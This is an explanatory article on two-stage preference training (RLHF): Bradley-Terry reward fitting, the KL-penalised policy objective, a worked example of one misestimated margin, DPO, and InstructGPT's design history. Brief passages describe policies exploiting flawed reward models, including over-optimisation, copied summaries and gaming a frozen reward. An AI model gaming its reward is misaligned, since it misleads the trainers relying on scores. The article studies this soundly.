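# Two-stage preference training: fitting a reward model, then optimising a policy against its estimated margins

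## From pairwise comparisons to a reward model and a policy

Two-stage preference training adjusts a language model so that its answers come closer to what people prefer. In the first stage, developers collect judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one" and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. In the second stage, they freeze the reward model and train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. Much of the literature calls this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, describe it as the standard framework for aligning large language models with human values. The procedure's weak point is that the second stage optimises the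 scores as if they were true, although they are only estimates. How much harm an error in the scores does depends on the arithmetic that connects the two stages.

### Prompts, responses and policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. For any prompt x (the text a user types in) and any response y, multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens gives π(y | x), the probability that the model answers x with y. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy, so the language model is a policy whose actions are complete responses.

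Preference training starts from a model that already answers reasonably well. Developers take a network pretrained on a large amount of text, usually fine-tune it on answers that people wrote, and keep a frozen copy as the reference policy, π_ref. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the pretrained network can also serve as π_ref.

The method also needs comparisons, in which an annotator sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on answers from many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one go into the dataset. It leaves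 out how strong the preference was and the reason for it, which could have been the correct name, the caution or the extra length.

Developers accept such limited data because comparing two answers is much easier than writing the ideal one. However, Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the data may teach coarse preferences about format or refusal but nothing subtle about truthfulness.

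### The Bradley-Terry model

Converting picks into scores requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley traces his interest to sensory testing, where tasters tire quickly and no instrument measures flavour. In one example from the 1952 paper, two judges compared roast pork from hogs fed three different diets. Bradley also acknowledges that Ernst Zermelo seems to have proposed the same model first, in 1929, for chess.

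The model gives each item a positive "worth" w, and sets the probability that item i beats item j at w_i / (w_i + w_j). Now write each worth as the exponential of a score, w = exp(r), and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the winner's worth. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, this gives

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The formula depends on the scores only through their difference, r(y) − r(y′), called the **margin** between the two responses. A margin of 0 gives a 50% probability that y is preferred, a margin of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%. The margin is the logarithm of the odds, so a margin of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

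*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that its trained labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Two independent labellers who each prefer y with probability p will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If every pair of answers had the same margin, 73% agreement would imply p of about 84%, or a margin of about 1.6. Real margins surely vary a lot from pair to pair, but they are often small enough that a sensible person could pick the other answer.

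The model can also be wrong. It gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent cycles where most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also uses one set of scores for all annotators, which can hide disagreement between them. In the pork data, the two judges each made ten comparisons involving the first diet; one picked it once and the other seven times. The pooled fit ranks that diet last, although it was the second judge's favourite. Liu and colleagues raise the same worry about language-model data, where annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

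### Fitting the reward model

To build the reward model, r̂, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number. They then fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed picks most probable.

Take one comparison, in which the annotator preferred y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser). Under the Bradley-Terry model its probability is σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)). For n independent comparisons the probabilities multiply. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign and averaging turns it into a loss to minimise:

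L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), summing over the n comparisons.

A pair adds 0.69 to the sum when its margin is 0, 0.31 when its margin is 1 in the right direction, and 1.31 when it is 1 in the wrong direction. The slope of each term with respect to its margin is −(1 − σ(margin)). So a pair the reward model already orders correctly by a wide margin barely changes the parameters, while a badly misordered pair changes them a lot.

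This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, r̂(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of numbers that the network computes from the text (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA) and η holds the weights. The margin is then η·[φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)], and the loss is that of a logistic regression with the difference in features as its input, no intercept, and "the first response won" as the outcome. In practice, training changes the features as well as the weights, but the loss keeps the same form. Zhao describes it as logistic regression on reward differences.

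If 73 out of 100 annotators prefer y to y′, and no other data bear on the pair, the best-fitting margin is log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. If all 100 prefer y, there is no best-fitting margin, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Bradley treated this as a boundary problem that seldom arises in applications, but it is common with language models because a pair often has only one label. The margins stay finite mostly because the same parameters have to fit thousands of other pairs and training stops early.

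Sharing parameters also produces margins for pairs that nobody compared. Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons but none between versions 3 and 4. The fitted worths of 0.229 and 0.143 still imply that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time. This works because tasters had compared both with versions 1 and 2. If the comparisons had fallen into two unconnected groups, the data could not have determined any margin between the groups. A reward model returns a margin for any two texts, linking them through learned features rather than shared opponents, and these margins may or may not be accurate.

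### Why only margins are identified

Take a fitted reward model and add a constant c(x) to every score for the prompt x. The margin between two responses becomes

[r̂(x, y) + c(x)] − [r̂(x, y′) + c(x)] = r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′),

which is what it was before. The predicted probabilities stay the same and so does the loss, so no quantity of comparisons could ever tell the two reward models apart. In statistical language, comparisons identify the scores only up to a constant for each prompt.

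Bradley and Terry's model has the same ambiguity in another form, since multiplying every worth by the same number leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. They resolved it by requiring the worths to sum to one. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that answers written by labellers averaged zero. Both choices are conventions, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Since the constant can differ between prompts, a 4 on one prompt and a 2 on another are not evidence that the first prompt got the better answer.

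The ambiguity also affects how to interpret evidence that reward models are unreliable. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, then used each to score one response, a correct answer about who created Superman. The scores varied widely, but some of the spread could come from a different arbitrary constant in each model's scores, which would be harmless. Only disagreement about margins matters, and it can't be measured from scores for a single response.

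### The second stage

With r̂ frozen, developers train the policy π to maximise, averaged over prompts,

J(π) = E[r̂(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of responses drawn from π. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], summing over all responses y.

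The penalty is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts weight on responses that are improbable under π_ref. The positive number β controls how strongly departures from π_ref are penalised. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain that the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop the policy collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

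This objective has an exact solution if π may be any distribution at all over responses. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. Both terms fit into one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r̂(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Define a new distribution q(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r̂(y) = β log(q(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put that into the sum, and the π_ref terms cancel:

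J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π ‖ q).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals q. So the best policy is q itself:

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z.

The second stage reweights the reference policy, multiplying each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A very large β leaves the reference policy almost unchanged. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest score.

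Dividing this formula for y by the same formula for y′ removes Z:

log[π(y) / π(y′)] = log[π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] + [r̂(y) − r̂(y′)] / β.

The log-odds between two responses shift by their margin divided by β. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores also leaves this shift unchanged, so the ambiguity in the first stage does not affect the second.

Dividing the estimated margin by a β below 1 magnifies it. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two responses, and their estimated margin is 1. With β = 1, the new policy picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, the same split as among the annotators. With β = 0.5, it does so 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' training runs, the odds become e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. The policy then almost always picks a response that 27% of annotators would have rejected. The division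 magnifies any error in the margin by the same factor.

Nobody computes this solution directly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Developers instead approximate it with reinforcement learning, most famously with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The formula describes the target of training, but a real network cannot represent every distribution, and a given run may stop well short of that target.

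### Scores without error bars

The second-stage objective uses the estimate r̂ in place of the true reward, so it treats the scores as ground truth. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that reward models fitted in the Bradley-Terry way "provide no uncertainty", only a single number. A margin of 1 shifts the log-odds by the same amount whether it rests on a hundred comparisons or is extrapolated to texts unlike anything an annotator saw. The KL penalty does not distinguish the two cases either, because β is the same for both.

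Hahami and colleagues derive a correction that lowers a score according to its uncertainty, a deduction the standard procedure does not make. If the uncertainty about a score follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, their cautious version replaces the score with m − s²/(2β). At β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.5 would lower a response's score by 1.25 points, more than the whole margin in the example above.

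Banerjee and colleagues simulated the consequences with three options whose true rewards they knew. They drew noisy reward estimates 1,000 times and optimised a policy against each draw. Random error alone, with no bias in the estimates, gave a policy that ignored the noise a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy, which chose among the three options at random. Accounting for the noise reduced that chance to 0.15%. The example favours this method, because the worst option also had the noisiest estimate and the method was given the exact noise level of each estimate, which nobody knows for a real reward model.

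The second stage also makes no further use of the comparisons. For example, the reinforcement learning in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, but ignores the preference labels and gets all its rewards from an existing open reward model. The developers knew that such scores can mislead, so they put this stage last to shorten the time the policy spends optimising a reward it could game. They also left out instruction-following prompts because the reward model could not reliably judge complex constraints. Both precautions are sensible, but neither changes how much the objective relies on the scores. Developers can also collect new comparisons on the improved policy and repeat both stages, as the InstructGPT team did to some extent. Within a single round, though, the annotators' choices cannot correct a wrong score once the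 reward model is frozen.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons in one supervised step, without fitting a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry model and the KL-penalised objective, but uses β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability as each response's score.

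## A three-answer example of how one wrong margin changes the policy

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is correct and clear, B is correct but too vague to help, and C is fluent and wrong. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so its mean true reward is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. With so few answers, we can work out with a pocket calculator how an error in the reward model changes the trained policy.

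### Fitting the scores

Annotators compare A with B 1,000 times and prefer A 731 times, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a margin of 1. They compare A with C only three times and prefer C twice. They never compare B with C.

Only margins matter, so we can set B's score to 0. The first set of comparisons gives A a score of log(731/269), or 1.00, which is correct. The best-fitting margin of C over A is log(2/1) = 0.69, so C's fitted score is 1 + 0.69 = 1.69. C's true reward is −1, so the reward model overrates it by 2.69 and ranks it first, although it is the worst answer.

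This takes some bad luck. With a true margin of 2 in A's favour, C should win a comparison about 12% of the time. A then wins all three with probability 68%, C wins once with probability 28%, twice with probability 3.8%, and three times with probability 0.2%. So a result at least this misleading turns up about once in 25 tries. That is rare for one pair, but a preference dataset has many thousands of pairs, and most of them get fewer than three judgements. (A real reward model also shares parameters between pairs, which may correct a fluke like this one or spread it to similar answers. The example leaves that out.)

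### From scores to policies

The second stage multiplies each reference probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 1 and the true rewards, the three products are 0.45 × e = 1.223 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.10 / e = 0.037 for C. Dividing by their sum, 1.710, gives the best policy π*, with probabilities 0.715, 0.263 and 0.022.

With the fitted scores, only C's product changes, from 0.037 to 0.544. The sum is now 2.217, and the trained policy π̂ has probabilities 0.552, 0.203 and 0.245 for A, B and C. A and B keep their correct odds of e to 1 against each other, but both lose probability to C. The mean true reward is 0.69 under π* but 0.31 under π̂, which is lower than under the reference policy that training started from.

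The same calculation for other values of β gives:

| β | Probability of C, true scores | Probability of C, fitted scores | Mean true reward, true scores | Mean true reward, fitted scores | Mean estimated reward, fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8% | 16.4% | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.2% | 24.5% | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 43.9% | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.24 |
| 0.1 | about 0% | 99.6% | 1.00 | −0.99 | 1.69 |

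The last column is what the trainer would see. The reference policy earns 0.62 under the fitted scores, so every run looks like an improvement, and the runs with smaller β look better when they are actually worse. At β = 0.1, the estimated reward is at its highest, but the policy gives the wrong answer almost every time.

Trainers also watch the KL divergence from the reference policy, but they couldn't detect the error from it either, because the policies trained on fitted and true scores move about equally far from the reference, in different directions. At β = 1 the divergence is 0.17 for the policy trained on fitted scores and 0.16 for the one trained on true scores. At β = 2 both are between 0.04 and 0.05.

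### The exact loss

Mean reward leaves out the KL penalty, which is part of what the second stage maximises. To measure the damage in the stage's own terms, let J(π) be the penalised objective computed with the true rewards. The rearrangement that gave the closed-form policy writes it as β log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*), and at π = π* the divergence is zero. Subtracting J(π̂) from J(π*) removes log Z and leaves

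J(π*) − J(π̂) = β·KL(π̂ ‖ π*).

This is exact for errors of any size. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proves a version for multi-step decisions, where the divergence is between whole sequences of actions.

At β = 1 the divergence is 0.40, so the loss is 0.40. J is 0.54 for the best policy and 0.14 for the trained one. The reference policy has no penalty, and its J is 0.35. The trained policy has a lower J than the reference policy at all four values of β in the table, including β = 2, where its mean reward is slightly higher than the reference policy's.

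A policy can also fall below its starting point outside this invented example. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, simulated reward models fitted with random noise added to protect users' privacy, then computed the resulting policies. At β = 1 and with 100 comparisons, 97% of their 30 runs ended below the reference policy on the penalised objective. More data fixed this, with the share falling to 13% at 500 comparisons and to zero at 1,000. The percentages will not carry over to ordinary reward models, because the added noise makes these ones less accurate.

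### Why small errors cost little

The error in an answer's score is e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y), which is 0 for A and B and 2.69 for C. Comparing the two closed-form policies shows that π̂ is π* with each probability multiplied by exp(e(y)/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

Now introduce the error gradually. Let the scores be r + t·e, with t running from 0 (the true rewards) to 1 (the fitted scores), and let π_t be the best policy for those scores. Define K(t) as the logarithm of the mean of exp(t·e/β) under π*. Its first derivative is the mean of e/β under π_t, and its second derivative is the variance of e/β under π_t. The loss at t is

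β·KL(π_t ‖ π*) = β[t·K′(t) − K(t)].

Differentiating this, the K′ terms cancel and leave β·t·K″(t), which is (t/β) times the variance of e under π_t. Cho and Sun reach the same derivative in proving their bound. Adding it up from 0 to 1 gives the whole loss:

loss = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t·Var_π_t(e) dt.

If the error is small compared with β, the policy hardly moves along the path, and the variance stays close to its value under π*. The integral of t from 0 to 1 is one half, so

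loss ≈ Var_π*(e) / (2β).

The exact formula also gives zero loss if the reward model overrates all three answers by 2.69, because the variance is then zero at every t. Errors affect the loss only through the differences between them, so underrating both A and B by 2.69 causes exactly the same loss as overrating C by 2.69.

The approximation is quadratic in the error, so halving a small error cuts the loss to about a quarter. This is because π* maximises the objective, which therefore has zero slope there. A small error moves the policy by an amount proportional to the error, and the objective falls in proportion to the square of that move. If C's score were wrong by 0.27, a tenth of the error in the example, the loss at β = 1 would be 0.0009, compared with 0.0008 from the approximation.

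That protection applies to the penalised objective, J, but not to the mean true reward. The mean true reward is not at its maximum at π*, because the penalty keeps the policy from moving further towards higher-reward answers, so a small error changes it roughly in proportion. With the error of 0.27 it drops by 0.011, about twelve times the penalised loss. In J, a smaller penalty offsets most of that drop, because the policy is also nearer the reference policy. The 0.011 is the relevant loss for anyone who cares about the answers themselves and treats the penalty as a precaution. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that an algorithm with very low losses on the penalised objective may not do well on plain reward.

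Still, because the loss is quadratic in the margin error, it falls quickly with more data. If annotators compared A and C n times, the fitted margin would typically miss by about 3.1/√n. Squaring this in the approximation at β = 1 gives an expected loss of about 0.1/n. A hundred comparisons would bring the loss to about 0.001, and doubling the comparisons would halve it. If the loss were proportional to the error, halving it would take four times as many. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to prove the faster 1/n rate in general for the two-stage problem. Earlier analyses had needed a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of the best policy. Zhao, Ye and colleagues showed that a number proportional to 1/ε is enough when ε is small and the reference policy covers the possible answers well.

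Liu tested the small-error form of the formula numerically on seven problems in which a learner knows the rewards but must estimate how its actions change its situation. With a million samples for each action, the estimation errors were small, and the predicted and measured losses agreed to within 2.1% on all seven problems.

### Why the approximation fails here

The error in the example is too big for half the variance of e to predict the loss accurately. At β = 1, the variance under π* is 2.69² × 0.0215 × 0.9785, or 0.153, which gives a predicted loss of 0.08. The exact loss is 0.40, five times as much.

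| β | J of the best policy | J of the trained policy | Exact loss | Small-error estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | −1.22 | 2.14 | about 0 |

The estimate is wrong because it weights C's error by how often π* gives answer C, which is 2% of the time at β = 1. The trained policy gives C 25% of the time because C is overrated. Along the path from true to fitted scores, the variance of the error grows from 0.15 to 1.34. The factor t in the integral also gives more weight to the end of the path, where the variance is largest.

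Suppose instead that the reward model underrated C by 2.69, giving it a score of −3.69. The small-error estimate is still 0.08, because squaring removes the sign, but the exact loss is only 0.016, about a twenty-fifth of the loss from overrating C by the same amount. The loss is small because the policy is avoiding an answer it should hardly ever give anyway. Underrating a good answer would cause a larger loss. But for a bad answer that the best policy rarely gives, two errors of the same size can cause very different losses depending on their direction, and a reward model's average error on a test set does not show the direction.

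Liu gives a bound that still holds as the policy changes. If the errors on any two answers differ by no more than β, the loss is at most three quarters of the variance divided by β, with the variance taken under the trained policy instead of π*. The example fails this condition at every β in the table, since C's error exceeds the others by 2.69. A bound that uses the trained policy is also of limited use before training, because the comparisons come from before that policy existed. A later section discusses the resulting question of coverage, meaning how well the compared answers represent the ones the trained policy will give.

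### What β does to an error

An error of 2.69 multiplies the odds of C against A by exp(2.69/β). That factor is 3.8 at β = 2, 14.8 at β = 1 and 218 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 it is about 500 billion, which is too large for a reference policy to offset by giving C only a 10% chance.

The small-error estimate is most misleading in this range. In the table, it falls to almost zero as β falls, even though β is in its denominator. A smaller β makes the best policy choose C less often, which removes C's error from the variance faster than dividing by β increases the estimate. Someone relying on the estimate would conclude that weakening the penalty had made the error less harmful, but the exact loss rose from 0.18 to 2.14.

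With correct scores, raising β from 0.5 to 2 lowers the mean reward from 0.87 to 0.54. With the fitted scores, β = 2 gives a higher mean reward than β = 0.5. The best β therefore depends on how wrong the scores are, which the trainer does not know.

Liu gives some guide to when an error in the scores counts as small, finding that the loss becomes quadratic once the error drops below β. For A and C, the typical error after n comparisons is 3.1/√n, which falls below β after about 10 comparisons at β = 1 but only after about 950 at β = 0.1. Ji and colleagues find a similar threshold for a learner that repeatedly tries one of K answers and sees a noisy reward. When β is above roughly √(K/T), where T is the number of trials, the penalty gives the objective enough curvature for the total loss to grow only logarithmically with T, apart from constants. Below that, the total loss grows like √T, as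 it would with no penalty. With three answers and 300 trials, this threshold is β = 0.1.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a more optimistic result in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They prove that a learner can use fitted scores without correcting for uncertainty and still achieve the 1/ε rate. Their argument is that if all scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer's probability can change by more than a factor of exp(1/β) from the reference policy, which limits how much the policy can favour an overrated answer. In their simulations, with six possible actions and β = 1, uncorrected scores did almost as well as methods that add a bonus for uncertainty.

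The guarantee weakens quickly as β falls, though. The number of comparisons sufficient for it to hold contains the factor (6/β)·exp(2/β + 1), which is about 120 at β = 1 and about 79 billion at β = 0.1. That many comparisons may not be necessary, so smaller datasets may work well. But because the sufficient number is hundreds of millions of times larger at β = 0.1 than at β = 1, the guarantee offers little reassurance about policies trained at the lower value, and the simulations do not test that case.

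### The same counts in DPO

The mistake came from the reward model, so it is tempting to think that a method without a reward model would avoid it. DPO's own score for an answer, called the implicit reward, is h(y) = β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]. For the counts in the example its loss, leaving out the division by the number of comparisons, is

−731 log σ(h_A − h_B) − 269 log σ(h_B − h_A) − 2 log σ(h_C − h_A) − log σ(h_A − h_C).

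If the policy can be any distribution over the three answers, DPO can set the two differences, h_A − h_B and h_C − h_A, independently. The sum of the first two terms is smallest when h_A − h_B = log(731/269) = 1.00, and the sum of the last two is smallest when h_C − h_A = log 2 = 0.69. These are the same as the reward model's margins.

To recover the policy at β = 1, we turn the differences back into odds. B is 1/e = 0.368 times as likely as A, since the reference policy gives them equally often. C is (0.10/0.45) × 2 = 0.444 times as likely as A. The probabilities must sum to one, so A gets 1 / (1 + 0.368 + 0.444) = 0.552, B gets 0.203 and C gets 0.245. This is the same as the two-stage policy, with a mean true reward of 0.31 and a loss of 0.40. The two policies agree at every β because the definition of h includes dividing the margins by β.

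Both methods would fail worse if C had won all three comparisons, because no finite margin would fit best. Unless something else kept the margin finite, both would push the probability of C towards 1 at any β, since a fixed penalty cannot offset a score that grows without limit.

DPO removes a network and a training run, but the two lucky wins for C are still in the data, and maximum likelihood gives them the same weight as in two-stage training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods produce the same policy for any number of comparisons, provided the reward model and the policy can express the same functions and both methods reach their exact optimum. The policies differ when the model classes, the data or the optimisation differ. For example, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues,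 2026) shows that even with unlimited comparisons, two-stage training can do better when the policy network is too limited to represent π*, and DPO can do better when the reward model is the limited network.

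## InstructGPT and the practice of freezing the reward model

In the three-answer example, annotators comparing a few of the trained policy's answers would soon have noticed how often it gave C, but by then the reward model was frozen. The original method kept training the reward model alongside the policy. Developers began freezing it around 2020, mostly to keep their software manageable and their labels reliable, although they already had evidence that freezing it could cause problems.

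### A reward model that kept learning

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons to train policies that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. As the policy trained, the researchers sent out its newest clips for comparison and kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected. They used the Bradley-Terry loss, assuming a 10% chance that a person had answered at random. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

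The researchers also tested whether the fresh comparisons mattered by running a version that collected every comparison at the start of training, which did poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The researchers concluded that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

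The labels in this test had no errors, because a program supplied them by picking whichever clip had the higher true score. But they covered only the behaviour of an untrained player. As the policy improved, it reached situations the early clips had not shown, and the reward model had captured only part of what mattered there.

### Why developers started freezing it

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Annotators picked the best of four responses. In the online version, the team refitted the reward model 19 times while the policy trained. In the offline version, annotators labelled only responses from the original model.

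The two versions did equally well with 5,000 labels on simple style tasks, such as continuing a story in a happy tone. On summarisation with 60,000 labels, annotators preferred the online policy's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% of news articles. Results varied considerably between training runs, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

But the online version was hard to run. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training could stop everything, and by the time the team identified a careless annotator, the reward model had often already learned from that person's labels. The online policy's summaries also copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, and annotators still preferred them to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators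 were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. If so, fresh labels could not correct the copying, because the people giving them used the same shortcut.

The Pong policy failed because its labels, though perfect, covered outdated behaviour. The summariser's labels were up to date, but they rewarded the wrong thing. Ziegler and colleagues judged that label quality limited their results more. They proposed working in batches: collect comparisons, fit the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, then collect more comparisons on the new policy. The labels then cover somewhat less of the policy's behaviour, but there is time to check them.

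Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, adopted batched data collection and switched to comparing pairs of summaries. They trained their annotators closely, who came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on written examples.

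The reward model still made errors despite better labels. When annotators improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. This model was biased towards length, and the policies learned to write longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also found that optimising too hard against the frozen reward model eventually made summaries worse. The next section covers this over-optimisation.

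### InstructGPT: from rankings to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* applied the procedure from the summarisation work, which had a single task, to almost anything a customer might ask. Most of the prompts came from people trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website, and nearly half of them asked for open-ended writing. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements.

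The team first collected contractor-written answers to about 13,000 prompts and used them to fine-tune GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

Next came the comparisons, on about 33,000 prompts. Reading a prompt takes time, so contractors ranked between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. For example, A > B > C > D gives six: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. The loss for this ranking is the average of six Bradley-Terry terms,

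−(1/6) [log σ(r̂_A − r̂_B) + log σ(r̂_A − r̂_C) + … + log σ(r̂_C − r̂_D)].

Nine responses give 36 pairs, so the dataset held somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the team dropped. The pair count overstates how much information the dataset held, because one person produced all the pairs in a ranking, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. Six independent pairwise judgements of four responses could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of these are consistent with a ranking.

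Pairs from the same prompt overlapped, so when the team shuffled all the pairs together and trained on them separately, each response could appear in up to eight updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. The team fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update. This also took less computation, since the network then had to score each response only once.

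The team used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, including the largest, which had about 29 times as many parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might fit the comparisons better, but its training was less stable and running it would have taken far more compute.

The team tested how well such a model predicts people's choices by splitting the contractors into five groups, training reward models on four and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose labels they had trained on. Both figures are close to the 73% of the time that contractors agreed with one another. But accuracy only measures whether the reward model puts two responses in the right order. The second stage also uses the size of the margin, and a reward model can order most pairs correctly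 while badly overrating a few responses.

### InstructGPT: training the policy

For the last stage, the team used about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels. The policy π was trained to maximise

E[r̂(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)],

where z is a piece of ordinary pretraining text. The first part is the penalised objective from the earlier sections. The reference policy was GPT-3 after two passes through the written answers, with some pretraining text mixed in.

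The team applied the KL penalty token by token, since the log-ratio for a response is a sum over its tokens:

log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σ_t log[π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where y_<t stands for the tokens before y_t. Each token has its own share of the penalty, while the reward model's score arrives only when the response is complete. With the team's β of 0.02, a token that has probability 0.4 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference costs 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014 points of reward.

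That penalty is very weak, because in the closed-form solution a margin of 1 would shift the log-odds between two responses by 50. But the run used only 256,000 responses, about eight for each prompt, so it probably stopped far short of that solution. Ziegler and colleagues had checked how close training comes to the optimum, using a small model with a known reward. After two million responses, the model's reward was still well below their estimate of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. How far a policy moves therefore depends on the length of training as well as on β.

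InstructGPT optimised its policy with PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). Each round of training began by sampling 512 responses from the current policy and computing their scores and KL penalties. A separate network, the value function, predicted how much reward to expect from each point in a response. The advantage is the reward obtained minus the reward expected. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

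Because the advantages are noisy estimates, a large step could do damage. PPO limits the step with the ratio ρ of a token's new probability to its probability when the response was sampled. For an advantage A, it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A),

where the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any above 1.2 with 1.2. If a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but going further adds nothing. If the advantage is negative, there is no further gain from going below 0.08. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all.

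Clipping doesn't protect against errors in the reward model. It limits how far each step moves from the latest policy, but InstructGPT's training had 500 rounds, so small steps could add up to a large change. Only the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference. If an overrated response is sampled, it gets a positive advantage, so it becomes more likely and is sampled more often in later rounds. PPO might never sample an overrated response that the reference policy gives once in a billion tries, whereas the closed-form solution takes every response into account. But training on similar responses can gradually make a rare one common.

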